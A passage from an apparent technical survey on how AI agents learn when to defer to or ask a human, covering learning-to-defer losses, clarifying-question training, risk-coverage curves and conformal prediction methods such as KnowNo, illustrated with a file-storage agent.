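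This method works only if the true outcome can be observed every time, as it can in weather forecasting. A storage agent could use it if the owner always underestimated how long they would need a file, because the agent could later check when they last opened it. But the agent can't check whether the owner was right to want the file kept. If it also corrected the owner's answers about that, it would be overruling them based on its own beliefs about what they want, which is the concern behind the fully updated deference objection.

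## Training an agent to defer

Whether a question is worth asking depends on how often the agent and the person would each be wrong. A designer could estimate these error rates separately and compare them, but researchers more often use examples or rewards to train the agent to decide when to ask.

### Deferral as an extra class

Gradient descent can't minimise the learning-to-defer objective directly. It trains a neural network by changing each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the loss. But the agent takes the option with the highest score, and a slight change in the weights usually doesn't change which option that is. The loss then stays the same, so the gradient is zero and the weights aren't updated.

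Researchers therefore minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function of the scores that should lead to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, built one by treating deferral as an extra class. A classifier with K labels gets K + 1 scores, which softmax turns into probabilities p. If the correct label is y and the person answers m, the loss is

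L = −log p_y − 1[m = y] log p_defer

Training on each example raises the score of the correct label. The second term also raises the score for deferring, but only if the person labeled that example correctly.

Suppose label y is correct with probability η_y for a given input, and the person is right with probability q. The expected loss is lowest at

p_y = η_y / (1 + q) and p_defer = q / (1 + q)

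so the trained model defers exactly when q is larger than every η_y. Take the spreadsheet that the owner edits daily. If "keep" is right with probability 0.80 and the owner is right with probability 0.99, the three options get probabilities of about 0.40 for "keep", 0.10 for "delete" and 0.50 for "ask".

To penalize asking, the designer assigns each option a penalty and weights its log-probability by a constant minus that penalty. With a penalty of 1 for a mistake, 0.05 for asking and a constant of 1.05, the model asks only if q exceeds the highest η_y by more than 0.05. It still asks about the spreadsheet, but it decides alone on the former colleague's report, where it is right 55% of the time and the owner is right 58% of the time. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) shows that many other classification losses extend to deferral in the same way.

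### What consistency guarantees

Mozannar and Sontag proved that their surrogate is *consistent*: as a model's surrogate loss approaches the lowest possible value, its decisions approach the best possible ones. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, give a bound for losses of this type:

excess deferral loss ≤ 2√(C × excess surrogate loss)

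C is an upper limit on the cost of any option. With C = 1, the bound guarantees decisions within 0.02 of the best only if the surrogate loss is within 0.0001 of its minimum.

The guarantee also assumes that the model can represent any scoring function. A real network can't, so it may make poor decisions even when it reaches the lowest surrogate loss it can. Researchers therefore looked for losses with a second property, realizable H-consistency, which means that if some model in the class H makes perfect decisions, minimising the loss within H also leads to perfect decisions. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Mozannar and Sontag's loss and several of its successors lack this property. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) provided losses with both properties for a single expert, and the 2025 paper extended the work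 to multiple experts.

The probabilities also need correcting. In the spreadsheet example, the model gives "keep" only 0.40, though "keep" is right 80% of the time. Dividing by 1 − p_defer recovers the 0.80, and p_defer / (1 − p_defer) should likewise recover the owner's accuracy. But an imperfectly trained network can give "ask" a probability of 0.6, which would mean that the owner is right 150% of the time. Verma and Nalisnick's 2022 one-versus-all loss avoids this by scoring each option separately.

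Some natural-looking training losses aren't consistent. Montreuil and colleagues consider a system that chooses both an expert and whether to acquire extra information for that expert. Suppose the first expert has a loss of 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it, while the second has a loss of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without the information. But if the designer multiplies an exponential loss for the choice of expert by one for the choice of information, the first expert scores 2√(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.60 and the second 2√(0.20 × 0.20) = 0.40. Training favors the lower score, so it picks the second expert because the first has a high loss with the information, even though the best choice doesn't use it.

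Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the deferral rule together. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) contrasts this with two-stage training, which leaves an existing model unchanged and learns only when to defer. Two-stage training suits an agent that somebody else has already trained. Both methods normally require the person's answer to every training example.

Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) drop that requirement in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*. Their system learns while it works, as the set of available experts changes, and receives feedback only on whether the option it chose was right. Under some assumptions about the scores, its total excess loss over T decisions grows no faster than T^(2/3), so cutting the average excess tenfold could take a thousand times as many decisions. The system also has to pick options at random sometimes, which is hard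 to accept when one option is to delete something.

None of this work solves the problem of an underdetermined objective. When the question is what the owner wants, the owner's considered choice is usually the correct label by definition, so q is close to 1. The agent should then act alone only if its best option is right with a probability above 0.95, which is Chow's rule again. But the agent learns that probability from its training files, where every old file was unused, so it will probably be almost certain that it should delete the old file that is in daily use. A consistent loss doesn't prevent this error, because it leads to the best decisions on inputs like those in training, and this file is unlike them.

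### When one decision affects the next

These losses treat every decision as separate, but when an agent clears a disk, its choices and the owner's both affect what it will find there later. If the owner tends to archive files instead of deleting them, deferring to them leads to a fuller disk and more decisions later.

Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, build the person into the environment by splitting each step into two layers. First, a switching policy looks at the state and at who was last in control, and chooses who acts next, d. That person or machine then picks an action with its own probabilities p_d(a|s), and the environment responds. From the switching policy's point of view, the chance of reaching state s′ is

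P(s′ | s, d) = Σ_a p_d(a | s) p(s′ | s, a)

The total cost is the sum of the cost of what happens in the environment, a penalty for each step that somebody is in control, and a penalty each time control changes hands. Because of the switching penalty, leaving a person in charge of an easy decision can lower the total. Suppose the owner's time adds 0.1 per file, each switch adds 0.2, and the agent needs help with the first and third of three files. If the agent takes back control for the second file, there are three switches and the owner handles two files, for a total of 0.8. If the owner stays in charge for all three files, there is only one switch and the total is 0.5.

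The algorithm starts without knowing how the person behaves. It records what the person and the machine do, works out which behaviours remain plausible, and chooses the switching policy that would perform best under the most favourable of them. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues prove that its average shortfall per step, compared with the best policy, falls towards zero. They tested it in simulated driving, where several teams of people and machines could share what they learned about the road. They assume that people act the same way however often control switches. A drawback of the algorithm's optimism is that it may have to let the machine try something to learn that the machine is bad at it.

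### Asking before it is too late

An agent following a one-step rule has no reason to ask about an action that does no harm by itself. Suppose the storage agent is about to remove a backup and will then decide what to do with the original file. Removing the backup does no immediate harm, but it makes a later mistake much worse.

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, compare deferring now with waiting one more step. Their setting is a fixed treatment policy that a hospital wants to use on its own patients. The system defers at time t if

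P(V_agent now < V_person now − c) > τ

The system compares the value of letting the doctor decide at this step with the value of deciding itself. Both values cover the rest of the treatment, including later deferrals. The system defers if the probability that the doctor's decision is worth at least c more, where c is the penalty for deferring, exceeds a threshold τ. This probability reflects uncertainty about how patients respond, which may change over time. The system estimates it by drawing many models of the patients' responses from a posterior distribution and counting those in which the doctor's decision is worth at least c more. With 100 models, c = 0.5 and τ = 0.3, it defers if the doctor's decision is worth at least 0.5 more in over 30 of them.

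The system works backwards from the last step, because whether it should defer now depends on when it would defer later. In tests on synthetic, semi-synthetic and real data with changing dynamics, Joshi and colleagues report a better trade-off between outcomes and the number of deferrals. The method needs records of how doctors at the new hospital treated similar patients. It also assumes that the rewards in those records measure the right thing. A designer could extend it to an unclear objective by sampling candidate reward functions as well as patient models, though this would take more computation.

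Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler trigger that also looks ahead, the variance of the return. Reinforcement learning already estimates the expected return E[R]. Because the return is the present reward r plus the discounted later return γR′, an agent can estimate the expected square in much the same way:

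E[R²] = r² + 2γ r E[R′] + γ² E[R′²]

The agent asks when the variance, E[R²] − E[R]², exceeds a threshold. In one test, a robot crossed a slippery grid with traps. It moved as intended less than half the time, while an expert's moves never slipped. The variance was high beside the traps, so the robot asked there. Four of the five states with the highest estimated variance were among the true top five. On a second map, which had a risky shortcut, only one of the five was.

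The robot trained without an expert, but it used its requests about as well as, or better than, a robot that had called the expert thousands of times during training. For a storage agent, though, the variance has the same weakness as action confidence. If deleting an old file always earned +1 in training, the agent estimates zero variance for deleting one, regardless of what the owner wants.

### Training without the person

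Having a person present for thousands of practice runs is usually too expensive, and during training there may be nothing to ask about. Danesh and colleagues built the benchmark YRC-Bench to study this problem. The agent, called the novice, has mastered its training tasks. At test time it faces different tasks, and at each step it decides whether to act itself or let an expert act. The designer has to choose the rule for that decision in advance, without access to the test tasks or the expert.

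The researchers train a second copy of the agent on only a few of the training tasks, so that it does badly on the rest. This weakened copy acts as the novice, and the fully trained agent acts as the expert who helps it. The designer tries many rules for when to ask for help on this pair and keeps the one that gets the highest reward. The weakened copy should struggle about as much as the real agent will on the test tasks, so someone has to know roughly how badly the agent does on them. The researchers excluded environments where they couldn't get a close enough match.

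Each rule's score combines its results at six penalties for asking, which range from one sixth of the expert's average reward per step to the full amount. At the highest penalty, an agent that always hands control to the expert earns about zero.

The comparison covered more than 2,600 rules trained with 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and robot manipulation. No method came first in more than three environments. Methods that used the rehearsal did best in 14 of the 19, which is some support for it, but most of them performed far worse than a reference policy trained directly on the test tasks with the expert.

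To find out why, Danesh and colleagues replaced one part of the process at a time. Choosing among the same rules with perfect knowledge of their test performance helped little, except in CoinRun and one other game. Supplying better candidates, taken from the reference policy's training, helped substantially in 10 environments. The rehearsal was therefore mostly good enough, and the problem was the available rules, such as a threshold on a single confidence score. In 15 environments, the reference policy also did better when its input included the raw observation instead of just the novice's features or action probabilities. This fits the earlier finding that a CoinRun agent's features had apparently lost information about the coin.

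The weakened copy has the same objective as the full agent but is worse at achieving it. The rehearsal therefore prepares an agent for tasks that are too hard, not for objectives that are unclear. A closer rehearsal would pair agents trained on different candidate objectives. One copy of the storage agent could delete files by age while another, playing the owner, deletes them by use. The rule for asking would have to identify the files on which they disagree. Danesh and colleagues didn't test this approach, and it would require knowing the candidate objectives in advance.

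### Rewarding good questions

Language agents need to learn both when to ask and what to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward the two separately. Their method, CIGAsk, adds an information-gain reward for each question to the usual reward for a correct final answer. The information-gain reward measures how much the user's reply raises the log-probability of the correct answer, as computed by a frozen copy of the model. Deng and colleagues' reward is similar but uses the log-probability of the user's goal. Suppose a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward" and the table lists 2018 and 2019. If the agent asks which year the user means, the reply makes the correct figure much more likely. If it asks for "more context", the user just restates the question, and the agent receives almost no information-gain reward.

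This reward does not cover conversations in which the model never asks, so Li and colleagues add a bonus based on whether annotators marked the request as ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly earns no bonus. If a request is ambiguous with probability p, the expected bonus is 0.6p − 0.3 for asking and −0.3p for not asking, so the bonus alone favours asking when p exceeds one third.

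They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the user and tested it on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. The answer score measures the overlap between the words of the model's answer and the correct one:

| Version | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always asks first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompted to choose | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
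| Trained on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Rewarded for the answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Answer and information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer and ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three rewards (CIGAsk) | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The bonus mostly affects how often the model asks, and the information gain makes its questions more useful. Training the model to copy example conversations improved its answers but did not teach it to ask questions.

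Asking about 26% of clear requests would make most of the model's questions unnecessary, because only about 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 requests, the model would ask about 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, so six in ten of its questions would be unnecessary. A different base model, Gemma-2-9B, trained with the same recipe, asked about 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones, which would make one question in six unnecessary. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be chance.

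Poor answers during training also discourage asking. When a 3-billion-parameter model simulated the user, the trained agent asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous requests. In a check of eight conversations, that simulated user answered in line with its own intention only once, while a 7-billion-parameter one did so every time. An agent trained by a careless owner could similarly learn that asking is useless.

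### Questions that people can answer

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, to question a user before a separate coding agent starts work. They first removed information from 700 descriptions of software problems and checked which omissions were associated with failure. Error messages seemed to matter most, followed by details of how to implement the fix, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

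CLARITI's reward averages four scores, each of which a judge model assigns:

- whether the description already contains the answers
- whether the questions are specific to this problem
- whether the user could answer them
- how much the missing information usually matters

A set of questions that fails one check gets no credit for later checks. This order prevents some easy tricks, such as scoring well on answerability by asking only for facts the user has already given. The first check removes such questions.

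On 250 incomplete problems, with GPT-5 as the simulated user, the same coding agent achieved these results:

| Who asked the questions | Problems solved | Questions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| CLARITI before reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the importance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
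| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the complete description | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI closed three quarters of the performance gap between incomplete and complete descriptions. It solved only three more problems than GPT-5, so the more convincing result is that it asked fewer questions.

Removing the answerability reward lowered the coding agent's performance so much that Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue unanswerable questions harm the agent by cluttering its context. But GPT-5 nano's questions were answerable just as rarely, about 34% of the time, and the agent still solved 29.6% of the problems with its help. Even CLARITI's questions were answerable only 37% of the time. The judge counted a question as answerable if the complete description contained the answer, but a real user may know more or less than that description contains.

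### Costs that make an agent always or never ask

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, put the cost of a mistake directly into the training of a household robot. The robot helps simulated people over several days and can ask about their general intention or about a specific task. One version minimises

L = c_err · e · P(act) + c_ask · P(ask)

Here e is 1 if acting without asking would lead to a mistake, and 0 otherwise. If the chance of a mistake is known, the robot minimizes the loss by always asking when that chance is above c_ask / c_err and never asking when it is below.

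Badly set penalties can train an agent to ask always or never. Suppose a robot would be wrong on 20% of steps, but nothing it observes shows which ones. If the penalty for asking is a tenth of the penalty for a mistake, the robot learns to ask every time. If it is three tenths, the robot learns never to ask. No choice of penalties makes it selective, because it can't tell which steps it would get wrong. Singi and colleagues' comparison robot had a simpler version of this problem. Its expert was always right, so without a penalty for asking, the robot would have learned to call the expert at every step.

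He and colleagues also have the trained robot ask whenever P(ask) exceeds c_ask / c_err, which seems to count this ratio twice. With a ratio of 0.1, training already favours asking once a mistake is more than 10% likely. The threshold makes the robot ask even when P(ask) is only 0.11. An ideal model would output only 0 or 1, so the threshold wouldn't matter, but a less certain model would ask too often.

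Their main version uses reinforcement learning. Acting correctly without a question earns 1, and acting wrongly earns −1. A necessary question earns 1 − c_ask, and an unnecessary one −c_ask. If a question is necessary with probability p, asking earns p − c_ask on average and acting earns 1 − 2p. Asking is then better only if

p > (1 + c_ask) / 3

Even with no penalty for asking, the robot should act unless the chance of a mistake is above one third. That threshold may be fine when the mistake is fetching the wrong cup. If the penalty for a mistake were 20, as in the storage example, and c_ask were 0.2, the robot should start asking when the chance of a mistake reaches about 5%. Trinh and colleagues' reward on HiL-Bench made asking worthwhile above about 15%.

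Both trained versions completed tasks with high accuracy and asked fewer questions than the alternatives that asked the most. They often asked many questions at first and fewer as they learned about the person. A robot prompted with two examples was also accurate but asked most often. Some prompts designed for careful reasoning led to too few questions.

He et al. summarise the trade-off between accuracy and asking questions as accuracy divided by one plus the number of questions per step. This measure can penalise asking too heavily. A robot that asks one question at every step and is always right scores 0.5, while a robot that never asks and is right 51% of the time scores 0.51. The measure would therefore be a poor guide for an agent that can delete files.

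### Where the labels come from

All of these methods need some sign that a question was called for:

| Method | What counts as a reason to ask | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and Sontag's loss | The person is more likely to be right | Recorded answers and correct labels |
| CIGAsk | The request is ambiguous | Annotators |
| CLARITI | The description lacks something important | Information that a model deleted |
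| PACT | Acting alone would go wrong | A judge that knows the simulated person's intention |

The PACT label depends partly on luck. Suppose the owner wants 70% of old files in daily use deleted, and the agent would delete them all. The judge then marks 70% of these cases as needing no question. An agent trained to copy the most common label learns not to ask. An agent trained with the cost-weighted loss and a ratio of 0.1 learns to ask in every case, because a 30% chance of a mistake is too high.

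When the objective is a reward function, annotators have no sentence to mark as ambiguous. A designer could instead generate labels from the candidate objectives. If these are "delete old files" and "delete unused files", the designer could mark files that should be deleted under only one of them as reasons to ask, then train the agent on those labels. The agent would learn to recognise such files without solving a planning problem for every candidate each time. But the labels wouldn't account for any objective the designer hadn't thought of.

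Li and colleagues suggest replacing annotators with a measure of how much a model's answers vary. That would be cheaper, but Tomov and colleagues found that these measures perform nearly at random on ambiguous questions.

### Does the skill transfer?

Most of the evidence for transfer comes from new material with familiar kinds of gaps. CLARITI learned from one collection of software projects and also worked on another, where a different model had removed the information. It reportedly still struggles when noticing a gap requires a deep understanding of the code. Trinh and colleagues' model learned to ask questions about databases and then asked better questions about software.

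Li and colleagues also report CIGAsk results on two other question-answering datasets, but they retrained the model on each one. These results show that the training method works on other datasets, but not that a trained model's skill at asking carries over to new data. Without retraining, the model trained on PACIFIC asked clarifying questions on 5.6% of requests in one set of general-knowledge questions and 9.4% in another. Some of its questions were sensible, such as which year the user meant by "this month". But neither set labels which requests are ambiguous, so the number of unclear requests it missed is unknown.

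A harder test would leave one kind of ambiguity out of training. Researchers could train an agent to ask about missing dates and products, then give it a task with a missing rule about what it may access, the kind of gap that agents in AM-Bench almost never noticed. Similarly, they could train the storage agent on files where age and use conflict, then test it on files where size and ownership conflict. If it asked only about old files in daily use, it would have learned a rule about those files rather than a general habit of asking when criteria conflict.

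## Setting the threshold: coverage against risk

However an agent learns to defer, its designer must choose the threshold at which it hands over a decision. A stricter threshold prevents some avoidable mistakes but can waste the owner's time. The designer can measure both effects on a calibration set, made up of decisions with known right answers that were not used in training, and can use the results to put an upper limit on the error rate to expect in use.

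### Reading a risk–coverage curve

To draw a risk–coverage curve, the designer runs the agent on the calibration set, sorts its decisions by the trigger and moves the threshold from one end to the other. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, made up of the share of decisions that the agent takes itself and the error rate among them. Suppose the storage agent's designer has 1,000 labelled files and wants to compare two triggers, low action confidence and disagreement between candidate objectives:

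| Coverage | Errors with action confidence | Selective risk | Errors with disagreement | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 5.0% | 50 | 5.0% |
| 90% | 18 | 2.0% | 27 | 3.0% |
| 70% | 14 | 2.0% | 7 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 12 | 2.4% | 1 | 0.2% |

A trigger that handed over files at random would give a flat line at 5%, because it would remove right and wrong decisions in the same proportion. A perfect trigger would reach zero errors at 95% coverage. The lower curve is better at any given coverage, but these two curves cross. Action confidence does better at 90% coverage because it catches files for which the agent has no clear choice of action. It misses the old files in daily use, which the agent deletes with high confidence. Below 90% coverage, it mostly hands over files that the agent would have handled correctly, and the selective risk eventually rises.

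Comparing triggers at the error rate or workload that the application allows is more useful than comparing the areas under their curves, as researchers often do. The areas would not show that the curves cross, and they give weight to levels of coverage that the designer would never choose. The curves leave out the owner's mistakes, so a designer who expects some should also plot the error rate over all 1,000 decisions.

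Which trigger works better can depend on the data. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* compared the highest softmax probability with a measure of how much a network's output varies when random parts of it are switched off. The two triggers had nearly identical risk-coverage curves on two collections of small images. On ImageNet, a larger and harder collection, the error rate at 60% coverage was 10% with the softmax probability and more than 20% with the other trigger.

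### A threshold with a guarantee

The error rate on a calibration set is only an estimate. Suppose the agent made no errors in 300 autonomous decisions. If its true error rate were b, the probability of that result would be (1 − b)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when b is 0.99%. The designer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. For e errors in n decisions, the upper bound is the value of b that solves

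Σ_{j=0}^{e} C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j decisions out of n, and δ is the designer's accepted probability of a wrong bound. Three errors in 300 give a measured error rate of 1% but an upper bound of about 2.6%. Only decisions the agent makes itself count towards n, so at 60% coverage the designer needs 500 labelled files to get 300 usable ones.

This calculation assumes that the designer fixed the threshold beforehand. Anyone who tries many thresholds and keeps the best will tend to pick one that was lucky on the calibration set. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm corrects for this:

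1. Sort the m calibration examples by confidence and start with a threshold in the middle.
2. Calculate the bound with δ/k in place of δ, where k is log₂ m rounded up.
3. If the bound is below the target risk, try a laxer threshold halfway along the remaining range. Otherwise try a stricter one.
4. After k attempts, return the last threshold and its bound.

Each attempt halves the range, so k attempts are enough to search it. Because each bound fails with probability at most δ/k, the probability that any of them fails is at most δ.

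With 1,000 examples, k is 10, so each bound needs 99.5% confidence to give 95% overall. If there are no errors in 300 decisions, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1.75%. To certify an error rate below 1%, the designer needs 528 error-free decisions, compared with 299 for a single threshold fixed in advance. In the table above, disagreement at 50% coverage produced one error in 500 decisions. The bound is just under 1% if the designer chose that threshold in advance, but about 1.5% if it was one of ten candidates.

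Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm with δ = 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they calibrated on about 5,000 images with a target risk of 1%. The network answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 2%, coverage was 84.7% on CIFAR-10 but only 21.3% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The test error stayed below the bound in every case they report. The guarantee holds even with a poor trigger, but coverage falls and the bound can end up far from the target.

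### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of options for each decision and guarantees that the set contains the right one with a chosen probability, 1 − ε. The agent can then act when the set contains one option and ask a human when it contains several.

The designer gives each of N calibration files a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right option. The designer then sorts the scores from low to high and sets the threshold q̂ to the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. For a new file, the agent keeps every option to which the model assigns a probability of at least 1 − q̂.

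Suppose nine calibration files have scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70, and ε is 10%. The threshold q̂ is the score in position (9 + 1) × 0.9 = 9, which is 0.70, so the agent retains options with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model assigns a new file probabilities of 0.60 for "delete", 0.35 for "keep" and 0.05 for "archive", two options remain and the agent asks. If it assigns 0.90 to "delete", only that option remains and the agent deletes the file.

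If the new file comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten. The right option is left out of the set only if that score ranks last, which happens one time in ten. This guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate.

The guarantee covers all decisions, including those the owner makes, so it is not a limit on selective risk. Suppose the agent asks about 80 files out of 100 and the owner gets all of them right. A guarantee of 85% accuracy still allows 15 errors among the 20 files the agent decides alone, which is a selective risk of 75%.

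### KnowNo

The best-known system that uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask a person is KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced for robots in *Robots That Ask For Help*. A language model reads an instruction and a description of the scene, then proposes four possible next steps. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and gives all five to the model as a multiple-choice question. The conformal procedure uses the model's probabilities for the five answer letters to rule out options. If more than one remains, the robot asks a person to pick one. For example, if the robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, it should ask which bowl to use.

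The basic conformal guarantee is an average over the calibration sets a designer might draw, so the success rate with a particular set can fall below the target. Ren and colleagues used a stricter version that holds with 99% confidence for the set drawn. To guarantee 85% success with that confidence from their set of 400 examples, a designer has to calibrate for about 89%.

In tests of KnowNo with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, the language model PaLM-2L chose a correct plan in 87% of tasks, up from 62% without help. The robot asked for help in 67% of tasks. A simpler rule, which adds options in order of probability until their total passes a fixed level, had to ask in 81% of tasks to be right as often. GPT-3.5 was strongly biased towards certain answer letters. KnowNo still met its target with that model, but asked for help in 86% of tasks. With PaLM-2L, the robot completed only 76%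 of tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan but not whether the arm can carry it out. The guarantee also assumes that people always answer correctly.

These results belong to the language models of 2023, and later work questioned the method as well as updating the models. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, checked whether the robot's questions were necessary. They had GPT-4 retrieve three similar past tasks, each with an explanation of which options were valid, and reason about the new task before choosing. They then either applied conformal prediction to the model's probabilities or simply had it name the valid options. The results cover 200 test tasks, with a conformal target of 85%:

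| Method | Success | Asked when the task was clear | Wrong or overconfident when certain | Kept exactly the valid options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% | 37.5% |
| Retrieved reasoning, conformal | 87.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 58.0% |
| Retrieved reasoning, options named directly | 96.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 93.0% |

KnowNo came within half a point of its target success rate, yet it asked for help on about half of the clear tasks and was often wrong when it didn't ask. Conformal calibration set the threshold correctly for overall success, but it couldn't improve the probabilities that determined which tasks fell on each side of it.

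Liang and colleagues describe a trade-off between the conformal version's guarantee and the direct version's better performance. The trade-off is smaller than it looks, because a designer can test the direct version on new tasks and apply the binomial bound. The direct version failed on 7 of 200 tasks. If nobody used those tasks to tune it, its failure rate is at most about 6.5% with 95% confidence, well below the 15% that the conformal target allowed.

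### Losses other than plain error

Deleting a temporary file by mistake is less serious than deleting a thesis, so the designer may prefer to limit the average loss. Conformal risk control does this for any loss between 0 and a maximum B. Let λ measure how cautious the agent is, and let R̂(λ) be its average loss on n calibration files. The designer chooses the smallest λ for which

n/(n + 1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

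where α is the highest acceptable average loss. The second term allows for the possibility that the next file causes the maximum loss. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that the expected loss on the next decision is then at most α, provided that more caution never increases the loss on any file. Ordinary conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 if the set omits the right option and 0 otherwise.

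Suppose the worst deletion causes a loss of 20 and the designer accepts an average loss of 0.1. With 199 calibration files, the second term alone is 0.1, so the agent must cause no loss on those files. With 999 files, the second term drops to 0.02, which allows an average calibration loss of about 0.08.

If asking always brings the loss to zero, more caution can't increase the loss. But an owner who sometimes answers wrongly can turn a good decision into a bad one, and then the condition fails. Selective risk doesn't satisfy it either, as the rise from 2.0% to 2.4% in the first table shows. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that for some losses that break the condition, the procedure can choose a threshold with an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum.

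*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one repair, which replaces the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee, but the agent may ask far more often than it needs to. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) finds that the condition matters only because it makes the procedure stable, meaning roughly that one extra example barely changes the result. Other stable procedures can therefore control risk too. Designers have begun to apply these ideas to agents. *CORA* (2026), for instance, keeps the rate of harmful actions among those that a phone-operating agent executes within a limit that the user sets.

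### When the agent changes its own data

Conformal methods assume that the calibration decisions and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The binomial bound needs the slightly stronger assumption that they are independent draws from a single source. A calibration set from March may not be valid in April if the owner has started a different project.

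An agent can also break exchangeability by acting. Suppose the storage agent would make ten errors on 1,000 files, all of them among 100 unclear files. Its error rate on the full disk is 1%. If it clears the 900 easy files first, its error rate on the remaining 100 is 10%, although neither the agent nor its threshold has changed.

People react to agents as well. An owner who notices that the agent deletes old files may start opening them now and then to protect them. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) studies this problem for controllers that share a space with other agents. A controller calibrated on how the others moved becomes more careful, and the others respond to its new behaviour, so its calibration data no longer describe them.

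Moving the threshold changes the agent's policy, and a calibrated threshold is strictly valid only for the policy that produced the calibration data. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a margin to account for this, based on how much a new policy could change the outcomes. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead reweights the old calibration data to match the new policy. Both approaches need an estimate of the new policy's effect. Without one, the designer has to collect new calibration data after each change.

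### From one step to a whole episode

A low error rate per step can add up over a long task. If each of 50 steps has a 1% chance of error, the probability of at least one error is at most 50%. This is the union bound, which adds up the 50 probabilities and holds however the errors are related. If the errors are independent, the probability is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. If 1% of episodes go wrong at every step and the rest at none, the probability is only 1%.

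An agent's confidence in each step doesn't show which of these cases applies, even if it is perfectly calibrated, meaning that steps the agent gives a 70% chance of success succeed 70% of the time. Lin and colleagues prove this with an example in which one coin flip decides both steps of a task. Each step succeeds half the time, and the agent correctly reports a confidence of 0.5 for each. If heads makes both steps succeed, the task succeeds half the time. If heads makes the first step succeed and tails the second, the task always fails. Multiplying the two confidences gives 0.25 in both cases.

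An experiment with Qwen3.5-9B measured how related a real agent's errors were. The agent attempted household tasks in ALFWorld with a limit of 50 steps, and a step counted as correct if it didn't take the agent further from the goal. If the steps had been independent, their error rates would have implied a 13.9% chance of getting all 50 right. The actual figure was 27.4%, so errors tended to occur in the same episodes. Assuming independence underestimated the chance of an error-free run here, but it could overestimate that chance for an agent whose errors are spread more evenly across episodes.

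The union bound is safe, but it requires a very low error rate per step. To limit errors to 1% of 50-step episodes, the designer has to certify a rate of 0.02%, which takes about 15,000 error-free decisions. Running 299 episodes without an error certifies the same limit directly. This takes almost the same number of steps, but somebody has to judge only 299 outcomes, and the errors within an episode can be related in any way.

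### Calibrating on whole episodes

KnowNo's version for longer tasks treats each episode as one calibration example, scored by the step at which the model gave the right option the lowest probability. The robot then uses the resulting threshold at every step. With probability 1 − ε, the right option is in the set at every step, so a person who answers correctly can keep the robot from making a mistake. The calibration episodes need to contain only correct actions, because a robot that hasn't yet made a mistake is still in the kind of situation those episodes cover.

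Ren and colleagues tried this with a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, some of which it didn't know. The target success rate was 75%, and the robot completed 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials.

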